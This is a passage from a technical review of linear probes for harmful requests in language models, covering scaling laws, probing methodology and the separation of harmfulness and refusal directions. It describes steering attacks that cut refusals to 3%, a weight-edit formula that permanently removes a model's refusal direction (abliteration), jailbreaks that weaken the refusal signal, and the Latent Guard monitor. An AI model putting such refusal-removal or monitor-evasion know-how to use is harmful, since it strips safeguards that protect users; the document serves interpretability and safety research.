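A clear linear direction also helps attackers, which is the "curse" in the title of Teo and colleagues' paper. Someone with access to a model's weights can steer the model along that direction until it stops refusing. Teo and colleagues argue that models become more vulnerable to this attack as they grow.

To test the role of width, Teo and colleagues added a bottleneck to Llama-2-7B-Chat that compressed its 4,096 dimensions to 2,048 and then expanded them again, and fine-tuned the model. The steering attack reduced the original model's refusals of harmful requests to 3%, but the modified model still refused 95%. A second method, which compressed part of the attention calculation, kept refusals at 94%. The same fine-tuning without that compression kept them at 66%, which means that much of the protection came from the extra training.

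These experiments narrow one model and don't compare small models with large ones. The paper's own result for a small model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, goes against the claim about size. Safe and harmful prompts separated less clearly in this model than in Llama-2-7B-Chat, yet it refused only 1% of harmful requests under attack. Weak linear separation evidently didn't protect it, although a model that small may have refused less often even without the attack.

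### Why other studies find little or no trend

Many published comparisons show little change with model size because their tests are too easy. In Llorente-Saguer's tests of Qwen3.5 models, for example, AUROC stays at about 0.99 from 0.8B to 9B parameters. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which followed a model through training, reports the same problem for concepts unrelated to safety. Median probe accuracy rose from 0.653 on the untrained model to 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint, and accuracy could no longer rank the later checkpoints.

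AUROC can also make a real improvement look small. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found a mean AUROC of 0.887 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.916 in Llama-3.3-70B, and described the smaller model's disadvantage as modest. But probe error (1 − AUROC) fell by about a quarter, from 0.113 to 0.084. This is a 9% reduction per doubling of model size, between the CC++ results for Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 on truth.

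A larger model may not help a probe that has learned the wrong distinction. Wang and colleagues' probes recognised no more of the unseen harmful requests in Llama's 70B model than in its 8B model. If a probe separates questions from instructions, it uses a difference that the 8B model already represents well, so it won't improve even if the 70B model represents harm more clearly elsewhere in its hidden states. Wu and Wei's matched pairs make such shortcuts less useful, so their probes can benefit from whatever the larger model represents better.

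Some properties may not become easier to read with size at all. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a power law for probes of "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) sampled more sizes within two families and found no such law:

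| Family | AUROC by model size |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.711 (0.5B), 0.792 (3B), 0.690 (7B), 0.754 (14B), 0.730 (32B) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.756 (2B), 0.660 (9B), 0.586 (27B) |

The two dips in Qwen2.5, at 7B and 32B, occur in the same two models whose errors lie above Wu and Wei's line for truth. The models' shapes may be part of the reason, since the 7B model has fewer layers than the 3B model and the 32B model has the same width as the 14B model. The steady decline in Gemma 2 has no such explanation, so a power law for one concept can't be assumed to hold for another.

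Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are more linearly separable in larger models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to detect grammatical sentences on 67 datasets in 25 models. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 94.0% in Qwen3-14B. Parameter count was the best predictor of the success rate.

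### Chat models, sparse models and refusal

Wu and Wei's results for harmful requests come entirely from base models, whereas most people use chat models. They tested the seven instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on true and false statements, using the last-token probe and 100,000 labels. The error was 13% to 40% lower than in the corresponding base models, and α was 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the base models, so the trend for these statements persisted after instruction tuning. It is not known whether the same is true for harmful requests, especially since safety training directly changes how models respond to them.

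The main results also cover only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, while mixture-of-experts models use only some of them. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, has about 35 billion parameters but uses three billion at a time. Its last-token probe had an error of 0.044 on truth. The line for dense Qwen3.5 models gives an error of 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at three billion, so neither count is the right N for the law.

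Factors other than parameter count also affect separability. In OLMo-3 7B, the last-token probe's error on truth fell from 0.286 after 10,000 pretraining steps to 0.111 in the released base model. The older Qwen1.5 models had higher errors than similarly sized models in every other family.

Above 72 billion parameters, the law is an extrapolation. For a Qwen2.5 model ten times that size, it would predict an error of about 0.004 on general harm. Labelling mistakes could hide an improvement that small. If 1% of the requests labelled harmful were really harmless, and the probe scored them like other harmless requests, they alone would add about 0.005 to the measured error.

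The laws also concern only detection. Wu and Wei didn't measure whether any of the models refused the harmful requests.

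## What a fair comparison of probes across model sizes requires

A larger model has longer hidden states and more layers than a smaller one. Its probe learns from fewer labels, and it may have been trained on different text. Any of these differences can widen or narrow the gap between the two probes' results, even if both models represent harm equally clearly.

### Width and Cover's theorem

A probe that reads one hidden state has 896 weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B. More weights make it easier to separate the training examples, whatever their labels. Cover's function-counting theorem gives the exact number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate. Take p points in d dimensions, placed so that no d of them are linearly dependent ("general position"). Of the 2^p ways to divide them into two classes, a flat boundary through the origin can separate

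C(p, d) = 2 [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose d−1)].

A probe's constant b means the boundary need not pass through the origin, and it counts as one extra dimension. For the four corners of a square, d is therefore 3, and C = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14. A linear probe cannot produce the other two of the 16 possible labellings, in which opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

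Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Any separable labelling of the existing points stays separable with at least one label for the new point. Both labels work if a boundary that separates the existing points can pass through the new one, and requiring it to do so uses up one dimension. Hence C(p+1, d) = C(p, d) + C(p, d−1).

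The share of labellings that are separable, C(p, d)/2^p, equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in p−1 tosses of a fair coin. For 1,000 prompts at width 896, this is the chance of at most 896 heads in 999 tosses, so only about one labelling in 10^159 fails. At width 5,120 none fails, because there are more dimensions than prompts. Both probes can therefore fit 1,000 random labels perfectly. With 5,000 prompts, the width-5,120 probe can still fit every labelling, but the width-896 probe can fit almost none. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) puts the capacity at two random examples per weight, or about 1,800 and 10,200 examples here. These counts are upper limits for real hidden states, since points that are not in general position have fewer separable labellings, according to *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data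 Structures* (2026).

Training accuracy therefore favours the larger model, but width alone doesn't help a probe predict random labels on new prompts. *To See or To Please* (2026) trained probes in three models that process images and text, using 1,000 randomly labelled examples. Held-out accuracy averaged 0.48 to 0.49 and didn't exceed 0.53 in any layer, while probes for a real difference between inputs reached at least 0.99.

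Width can still inflate a test score if the test set contains near-copies of training examples, because a wide probe can memorise more of them. Keeping related examples on the same side of the split avoids this. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) kept honest and dishonest answers to the same question together. The AUROC fell by less than 0.007 in most of its five models and by 0.019 at most.

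Another option is to compress every hidden state to the same length. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) multiplied hidden states by a random matrix to reduce each one to 64 numbers. This gives every probe the same number of weights, but it can make a signal hard to detect if it accounts for only a small part of the variation between hidden states.

Qwen2.5-14B and 32B both have a width of 5,120 coordinates, so the learning curves in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* allow a comparison at fixed width. On general harm, probes needed 5,500 labels to reach an error of 0.05 on the 14B model and 2,300 on the 32B model. On truth, probes on the 32B model needed more labels to reach errors of 0.20 and 0.15, but fewer to reach 0.10. Some difference besides width therefore matters, at least for harmful requests. However, the probes use every layer, and the 32B model has 64 layers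 to the 14B model's 48, so the comparison does not hold the number of layers fixed.

### The label budget

The fitted label law for truth gives these probe errors for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models:

| Training labels | Error at 0.5B | Error at 72B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.493 | 0.412 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.444 | 0.185 | 0.26 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.279 | 0.075 | 0.20 | 3.7 |
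| 100,000 | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.13 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 0.171 | 0.058 | 0.11 | 2.9 |

With 1,000 labels, the difference in error between the two models' probes is more than twice as large as with unlimited labels. The large model's probe has achieved 71% of its possible reduction in error from guessing, and the small model's probe only 17%. With 100 labels, both probes are still close to guessing, and the difference is about a quarter smaller than with unlimited labels.

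The ratio, which determines the slope on logarithmic axes, is distorted differently. It is too low at 1,000 labels and too high at 10,000. A study that uses the same number of labels throughout can therefore overstate the effect of model size on one scale and understate it on the other.

The law is only approximate when there are few labels. For the 72B model, the law predicts an error of 0.185 at 1,000 labels, but the measured error had already fallen to 0.15 by about 790. Researchers can avoid relying on the law by training probes with several different numbers of labels and comparing them where both models' error curves have flattened. They can also compare how many labels each model needs to reach the same error.

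### Layers, penalties and rounding

Using the same layer number in every model favours small models. Wu and Wei found that the best layer for probing truth was 16 of 24 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 64 of 80 in the 72B model, where layer 16 is only a fifth of the way through. Using the last layer favours large models, because it lowers their scores less. For their last-token probe, Wu and Wei instead chose among fixed relative depths, which for most models were 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%. Every model should have the same number of candidate layers, because the best of 80 noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of 24. The layer also has to be chosen on validation data, or some of this chance advantage will carry over into the test score.

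Reading only the last token also puts small models at a disadvantage. With 10,000 labels, a probe that learned to weight the last 64 tokens had an error 0.046 lower than the last-token probe's in the 1.5B model and 0.025 lower in the 32B model.

Regularisation is harder to equalise, because the same penalty can restrict one model's probe more than another's. Logistic probes usually add a penalty λ‖w‖² to discourage large weights. If one model's hidden states are ten times as large, its probe can produce the same scores with weights a tenth of the size, and its penalty is a hundredth as large for the same λ. Rescaling each coordinate to the same spread removes this difference. Width still matters after rescaling, because a signal shared by many coordinates needs only a small weight on each. A fixed λ may therefore be too strong for the narrow model's probe or too weak to keep the wide model's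 probe from overfitting. Wu and Wei rescaled the hidden states and chose among eight penalties from 0.0001 to 1,000 for each training sample.

Numerical precision matters when researchers compress a large model to fit it into memory but run a small one at full precision. Wu and Wei ran their models for CC++ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even whole numbers, so 300.2 and 300.9 both become 300. Rounding loses more in a model whose activations are larger relative to the difference between the classes, which need not be the bigger model. Duan found that compression alone rarely harmed a probe, which suggests that the effect is usually small, and using one format for all models avoids it.

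### Scores near the ceiling

Easy tests leave larger models little room to improve. With the most labels available, CC++ on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC between 0.898 and 1.000 on each of the 14 public datasets that Wu and Wei also tested with a word-count classifier.

Plotting probe error on a logarithmic scale makes small improvements visible when accuracy is near its ceiling, but it also magnifies noise. At an error of 0.005, a chance drop of 0.002 looks like a 40% improvement, so results this close to the ceiling need confidence intervals.

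Models with similar AUROC can also differ widely in TPR at 1% FPR. Among Llorente-Saguer's small models with an AUROC above 0.96, it varied by up to 0.34. Measuring it reliably requires a large test set, because the threshold depends on the highest-scoring 1% of harmless examples. That is 180 examples in Wu and Wei's test sets, which have 18,000 of each class, but only seven or eight in Llorente-Saguer's evaluation. The trend with size is not specific to AUROC. When Wu and Wei refitted their laws to the share of positive examples missed at 1% FPR, the typical deviation was 0.022 to 0.058, compared with 0.024 to 0.036 for probe error.

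### Control tasks

A probe may succeed by memorising instead of reading the property of interest. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a measure of this, called selectivity, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes used the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label from the same 45 and used that label in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

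| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large network is far better at memorising. Ranking representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 versus 31.4). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may have come from making each word's identity easier to read. The same could happen when comparing a small model with a large one.

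For harmful requests, the control labels must be based on a feature that several requests share. If every request gets its own random label, a probe learns nothing that applies to new requests, and its held-out AUROC stays near 0.5 however much it can memorise. Researchers could instead label whole topics at random, for example putting phishing and gossip in one class and explosives and medicine in the other, and test the probe on new requests about the same topics. A high score would show that the probe can succeed by recognising topics.

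*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar method for hidden states from different positions in a chain of reasoning. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. The real probes' AUROC was on average 0.28 higher than the second control's in one model and 0.26 higher in another, so the probes detected more than position. Wu and Wei ran no control tasks and relied on matched pairs to limit cues from individual words.

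*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the ideal control probe simply memorises each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a random task, since a representation may make words easier to memorise. This effect could vary between models of different sizes, so researchers should report the real and control scores as well as the difference.

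### Text, untrained networks and random directions

A text-only baseline scores the same for every model size, so it can't produce a size trend on its own. But a larger model may be better at using a cue in the text. In Wu and Wei's truth dataset, a classifier that saw one statement at a time had an AUROC of 0.85 on statements about given names, because the spelling revealed the answer. For example, "Gen'ichi" is a more likely given name for Genichi Kawakami than "Angelo".

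An untrained copy of each model, with random weights, shows how much separation comes from the input and the architecture. In *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025), small networks already separated two classes of artificial data perfectly before training, so training could not improve the score. Each model size needs its own untrained copy because width changes with size.

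The average AUROC of random directions is a weak control, because it is guaranteed to be 0.5 in the long run. Every direction is as likely as its opposite, and their AUROCs add up to 1. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tested random directions in six models and found an AUROC near 0.5 at every layer. The small spread of these scores is more informative than their average, since some of Llorente-Saguer's random directions scored much further from 0.5.

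### Training data within a family

Models in the same family may differ in the amount and kind of text they were trained on. The comparison overstates the effect of size if the larger model had more or better data, and understates it if the developer gave the smaller model extra training.

Wu and Wei's checkpoints of OLMo-3 show how much this can matter. With a million labels, the last-token probe had these errors on truth:

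| Model | End of first pretraining stage | Released base model |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.151 | 0.111 |
| 32B | 0.103 | 0.072 |

At the same stage of training, the 32B model's error is about a third lower than the 7B model's. But comparing the released 7B model with the 32B model at the end of its first training stage gives errors of 0.111 and 0.103, which might lead researchers to conclude that size hardly matters. The cleanest comparison uses models trained on the same text in the same order. When no such models exist, researchers can check several model families, because a trend that appears in several is less likely to come from one developer's choice of data.

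### Should a probe be simple or powerful?

Researchers who prefer simple probes want to know what information is easy to read from a model. A powerful probe can itself learn much of the task, so its success is weaker evidence about the model. The argument for powerful probes is that a model may store information in a form that no flat boundary can separate. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends using the best-performing probe, since a weaker one may miss information that is present.

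An unlimited probe would be useless for comparing model sizes. A model computes its hidden states from the request, so they can't contain more information about whether the request is harmful than the text does. If an unlimited probe could recover the full text from the hidden states of both a small model and a large one, it could classify the text directly, and both models would get the same score. Differences between sizes appear only when the probe or its training data is limited.

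The number of labels matters for the same reason. The truth dataset tests the probe on types of fact that are absent from the training set, so the probe has to rely on information stored in the model, such as where a man served or who wrote a book. By contrast, a probe trained on a million labelled requests can learn which combinations of topic, action and victim count as harmful, and the model only has to represent those three things. A probe that succeeds with a few dozen labels is therefore better evidence that the model itself distinguishes harmful from benign requests. For a team building a monitor, the error with plentiful labels is more useful, because the monitor can rely on distinctions learned by either the model or the probe.

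*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) combines accuracy and the effort of learning in one number, the length of a code for the labels. The code is shorter for a model that makes the labels easier to learn. In one version, a probe trained on the labels sent so far predicts the next block, and encoding a label to which the probe gave probability q takes −log₂ q bits. With two equally common classes, 1,000 labels take 1,000 bits if the probe only guesses. If the first 100 labels take 100 bits, and the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take 137 bits and the total is 237.

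The choice between a linear probe and a more powerful one may matter little for some properties. Wu and Wei replaced the last-token probe's linear classifier with a neural network with 256 hidden units in 13 base models. With a million labels, the probe's AUROC on truth changed by an average of −0.001. A linear probe is a reasonable default for harmful requests too, with a small neural network as a check because they did not report the same test there.

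### A protocol

1. Choose a family with at least four base models, the largest at least ten times the size of the smallest. Record how much text each was trained on and at which stage. Choose a second family to repeat the experiment.
2. Build matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Divide them into training, validation and test sets, keeping all rewrites of a request in the same set, and include several thousand harmless requests in the test set. Check that a text-only classifier does poorly and that the smallest model scores well below the ceiling.
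3. Run every model on the same text in the same number format. Save hidden states from the same token positions and relative depths.
4. Rescale each coordinate using the training set. Choose the layer and penalty on the validation set, from the same options for every model, and use the test set only once.
5. Train probes on 32, 100, 316 and 1,000 labels, and so on up to the largest budget available, with at least three random samples of each size.
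6. Repeat the experiment with random labels for whole topics and with an untrained copy of each model, using the same procedure.
7. Plot probe error against the number of labels on logarithmic axes, with one curve per model and confidence intervals. Report TPR at 1% FPR as well.
8. Attribute a difference to size only if it remains after the curves have flattened, is larger than the difference in the controls, and also appears in the second family. If the larger model leads only at small budgets, conclude that its probe needs fewer labels, not that it can separate the requests better.

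## Recognising harm and refusing it are separate signals

Comparing probes shows only how well they detect harmful requests. A model's refusals depend on another signal, which researchers learned to control before anyone had distinguished it from the signal for harmfulness.

### A direction that turns refusal on and off

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction controls refusal in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed candidate directions from the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, then tested the candidates by changing the model's activations. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary probing, where a direction only has to correlate with the label. Arditi and colleagues instead chose a direction whose removal stopped the model from refusing.

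They removed the direction by deleting each hidden state's component along it, as in amnesic probing, but did so at every layer and token so that no later layer could restore it. They added the direction by adding r to the hidden states.

Suppose r has length 7 and r̂, which is r scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request at (5, 5) has a component of 7 along r̂. Removing that component moves the request to (0.8, −0.6), where its component along r̂ is 0, and the model answers. A harmless request at (2, −1) has a component of 0.4. Adding r moves it to (6.2, 4.6), where its component is 7.4, and the model refuses.

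Anyone with access to a model's weights can make the removal permanent by changing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W̃ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W.

Whatever the input, the output of W̃ is perpendicular to r̂. Abliterated models come from edits of this kind.

*Which Words a Model Fears* varied the size of the intervention in eight models. Inserting harm-related words into a prompt raised refusal, and subtracting 1.5 times the model's typical shift along its own direction reversed 41% to 92% of that rise. Adding the same amount to the original prompts raised refusal by 0.04 to 0.39, on a scale where 1 means refusing every time. Halving the amount always produced a smaller effect, and shifts of the same length in random perpendicular directions changed refusal by at most 0.02.

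More than one direction can control refusal on its own. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found one direction in Gemma-2-9B for refusing harmful requests and another, about 75° away, for refusing requests about the model itself. Removing either direction mainly reduced refusals of the matching kind.

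The direction r that Arditi and colleagues computed could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two. The models mostly refused the harmful instructions used to compute it and mostly answered the harmless ones, so the two groups differed in both respects.

### Four kinds of request at two positions

Models sometimes answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, and these mistakes make it possible to tell the two properties apart. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues sorted plainly worded requests into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and answered, harmful but answered, and harmless but refused. They used the two groups that the model handled correctly as reference clusters, then checked which cluster each mistake was closer to. One version of their measure is

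s(h) = cos(h, μ_RH) − cos(h, μ_AH),

where h is the hidden state of the request, μ_RH is the centre of the refused harmful cluster and μ_AH is the centre of the answered harmless cluster. A positive score means that h is closer to the refused harmful requests.

They measured this at the request's last token and at the template's last token. At both positions the model has processed the whole request, but the mistakes fell into opposite clusters:

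| Mistake | Closer cluster at the request's last token | Closer cluster at the template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Hidden states at the request's last token group by whether the request is harmful, whatever the model does next, while those at the template's last token group by whether the model is about to refuse. This fits the earlier observation that models refuse far less often when the template tokens after the request are missing. Zhao and colleagues also examined neighbouring tokens, looking at harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused. The request's last token was the only position where both groups fell on the side that matched their true harmfulness in every model tested.

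These results are correlational, and each column has another possible explanation. At the request's last token, harmful requests that the model answers may resemble the ones it refuses only because they share topics and alarming words. But models often refuse harmless requests because they sound harmful, and the refused harmless requests still fell on the harmless side, which is evidence against this explanation. For the template's last token, Zhao and colleagues note that the model may answer a harmful request because, by that position, it represents the request as harmless. The hidden states would then still group by harmfulness, but by the model's mistaken representation of it.

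In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction at the request's last token and the refusal direction at the template's last token have a cosine of only about 0.1, or an angle of 84°. *HARC* (2026) found that the similarity varies from layer to layer. But showing that the two directions do different things requires an intervention, because a model could represent the same property along different directions at different positions, as the 73° angle between max-pooled and last-token directions illustrates.

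### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction, one at a time, to the hidden states of harmless requests in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and each made the models refuse. The refusal direction might produce refusals directly, while the harmfulness direction might make the request look harmful, which then leads the model to refuse it. Counting refusals after simple steering doesn't distinguish these effects either.

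They therefore designed a "reply inversion" test, in which recognising harm and refusing call for opposite words. They tell the model what a user wants, such as to make a cake, and ask whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In ordinary conversation, "Certainly" tends to open a helpful answer and "No" a refusal, but in this test a model that represents the request as harmful should answer "Certainly".

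A direction that makes a request look more harmful should therefore push the answer towards "Certainly". A direction that simply brings out words of refusal should push it towards "No". The presentation of the experiment illustrates this with two requests:

| Request | Normal answer | Change to the hidden states | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
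| Make a cake | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Add the refusal direction | No |

The cake example alone is inconclusive, because the answer would also have stayed at "No" if the refusal direction had no effect. In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction did have an effect: it changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". This is the opposite of what would happen if the direction made the request look more harmful.

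Zhao and colleagues changed the activations and the model's answer changed, which is causal evidence. This result also addresses much of their own objection about the template's last token. If the direction found at that token represented harmfulness, adding it should have had the same effect as adding the harmfulness direction.

### What "refusal" means in the test

Readers of a forum post about the experiment questioned its use of the word "refusal". One pointed out that the post's main text had reversed the two answers by stating that a harmful request would elicit refusal tokens. A harmful request calls for "Certainly", as the figure caption correctly states.

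Another reader asked whether the "refusal rate" in this test was the share of "No" answers. In the ordinary steering experiment, the term had meant the share of replies containing phrases such as "Sorry". If so, the reader argued, the refusal direction had not produced a real refusal, because the model had answered the question with "No" rather than declining to answer. This might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal.

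Zhao and colleagues confirmed that they had counted "No" answers. They explained that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name for a direction that brings out tokens expressing refusal, which vary with context. They left open whether a model has a higher-level concept of declining to answer or whether, for the model, refusing just means producing those tokens. The reader then asked what would happen if the prompt did not specify the two possible answers. Zhao and colleagues replied that the results were mixed, and that the model might ignore the question and decline, or give an answer similar to "No".

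The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that the refusal direction represents a decision to refuse, because a general tendency towards negative openings would give the same result. It also leaves unclear whether the model still judges the bomb request harmful. Taken literally, "No" means that the request could not cause harm, so treating it as a refusal token assumes that the judgement has not changed. Neutral labels, such as A for harmful and B for harmless, would test this better. The harmfulness direction should still move the answer from B to A, while a direction that only makes refusal words more likely should favour neither.

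The steering result doesn't appear reliably in every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it at first seemed to reverse 23%, but with a different steering strength and a random direction for comparison, it reversed none and pushed the answers towards "safe".

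### When harm registers but refusal doesn't

Zhao and colleagues used the same cluster scores to study jailbreaks, measuring harmfulness by the score at the request's last token and refusal by the score at the template's last token. For jailbreak prompts, the refusal score was negative overall, as it is for requests that the model answers. The harmfulness score stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak but not all. Some adversarial wordings therefore seem to weaken refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

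The first public version of the paper concludes that certain jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal "without reversing" the model's internal belief that a request is harmful. The published version changes this to "without suppressing", which is a stronger claim because a harmfulness score could fall by half without changing sign, leaving the belief weaker but not reversed. The earlier wording fits the evidence better, since the score remained large for only some of the prompts.

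*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found a similar pattern in attacks spread over several messages. In most settings, directions from the request separated harmful from harmless conversations better than directions from the template tokens. Both results are correlational. Showing that the loss of the refusal signal caused the model to comply would require an intervention that restored the signal.

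The right repair depends on which signal failed. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, a damaged representation of harm requires more or better safety data, while an intact one requires repairing the link between recognising harm and refusing. The paper tried to tell the two cases apart with a probe transferred from ordinary requests, but withdrew the attempt because the probe was too unreliable.

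Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness score to build a monitor called Latent Guard. An application can use it to stop the model's answer, or to let through a harmless request that the model would have refused. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It was also good at recognising harmless requests that the models had refused. It kept working after fine-tuning that made the models accept harmful instructions.

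The 75% accuracy was measured only on harmful requests, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate. The monitor's success on persuasion prompts is evidence that some information about harm remains available when a model complies. But that information may come only from the prompts' wording, since a word-count classifier did better than Latent Guard in tests by Mishra and colleagues.

### What OLMo's refusal signal depends on

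A model represents more about right and wrong than whether a request is harmful. Reblitz-Richardson studied how much of this moral information affects refusal, mainly using OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

Moral content and refusal developed at different stages of OLMo's training. To find moral directions, Reblitz-Richardson contrasted morally loaded text with neutral text, such as a driver stopping to help a fallen cyclist and a driver slowing down behind one. After only 1,000 steps, the moral directions had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with those at the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40°, and later training left them in place. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the base model. This is about twice what chance would produce given how the activations vary, so the base model had at most a weak precursor of the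 refusal direction.

To measure what each decision depends on, Reblitz-Richardson used activation patching with matched requests, for example one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's money honestly. The experiment had three steps:

1. Run both requests and save their activations.
2. Replace the activations of one request with those of the other, and measure how far its hidden state at the template's last token moves along the refusal direction. Do the same for a judgement direction, which separates approval from disapproval.
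3. Repeat the swap for only k directions of moral content, and divide the resulting movement by the movement from the full swap.

In outline, the restricted swap is

h′ = h + P_k(h* − h),

where h and h* are the activations for the two requests and P_k keeps only the part of their difference that lies along the k directions. If the full swap moves the refusal signal by 10 units and the restricted swap moves it by 3, the restricted swap reproduces 30% of the effect.

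| Moral directions swapped | Share of effect on judgement | Share of effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Swapping more moral content kept increasing the effect on OLMo's judgements, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Swapping a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the refusal effect, while swapping random directions reproduced almost none of it. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusal depends on a narrow harm signal and is unaffected by most of the moral content that influences its judgements.

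The evidence that moral content plays a limited part in refusal is stronger than the evidence that harm plays the main part. About 76% of the refusal effect came from outside the 16 moral directions, but swapping the harm direction alone also left two-thirds of the effect unexplained. Some of the remainder could come from topic or wording, which sometimes differ between the matched requests. For example, one representative pair contrasts making a toxin at home with storing household chemicals safely.

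The experiment is also small. It used 42 pairs for refusal. Reblitz-Richardson added 19 pairs as a replication, but none went into the set used for the judgement figures. In a simpler comparison of the two effects, the difference was 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −7 to 39. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 140 pairs.

Swapping activations moved the hidden state along the two directions, which is causal evidence about the internal signals. It doesn't show that the same content changes whether OLMo refuses. That would have been difficult to test because OLMo rarely refused requests that were harmful only in their purpose. In a series of requests ranging from planning a household budget to laundering money, it refused at most about 17% at any level.

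A further experiment measured replies, with less clear results. Deleting the judgement direction at one layer raised OLMo's refusals of 100 harmful requests from 62 to 74, while deleting random directions changed none. Judgement and refusal are therefore not fully independent even in OLMo, unless the judgement direction includes something else that affects refusal. Deleting the refusal direction at the same layer also raised refusals, to 78, with 33 new refusals and 17 new answers. Removing a refusal direction by editing the weights eliminated refusals, as expected, so the result depends heavily on how researchers remove a direction.

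### Llama, where refusal and moral judgement overlap

Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result in the same swap experiment. At layer 12, swapping the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while swapping the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the refusal effect. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on broad moral content. OLMo's figures at layer 12 were 43% for refusal and 53% for judgement, so its gap between refusal and judgement is much narrower at this layer.

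Reblitz-Richardson also edited a refusal direction out of the weights and tested the models on held-out harmful requests and 48 moral dilemmas with fixed answer choices:

| Model | Refusals before and after | Accuracy on moral dilemmas before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

In OLMo and Qwen, the edit eliminated refusal and changed moral judgement no more than removing random directions did. In Llama, the edit removed only about half of the refusals and also damaged moral judgement, while removing random directions left its accuracy at about 75%. These are changes in the models' answers, so they are stronger evidence about behaviour than the swaps.

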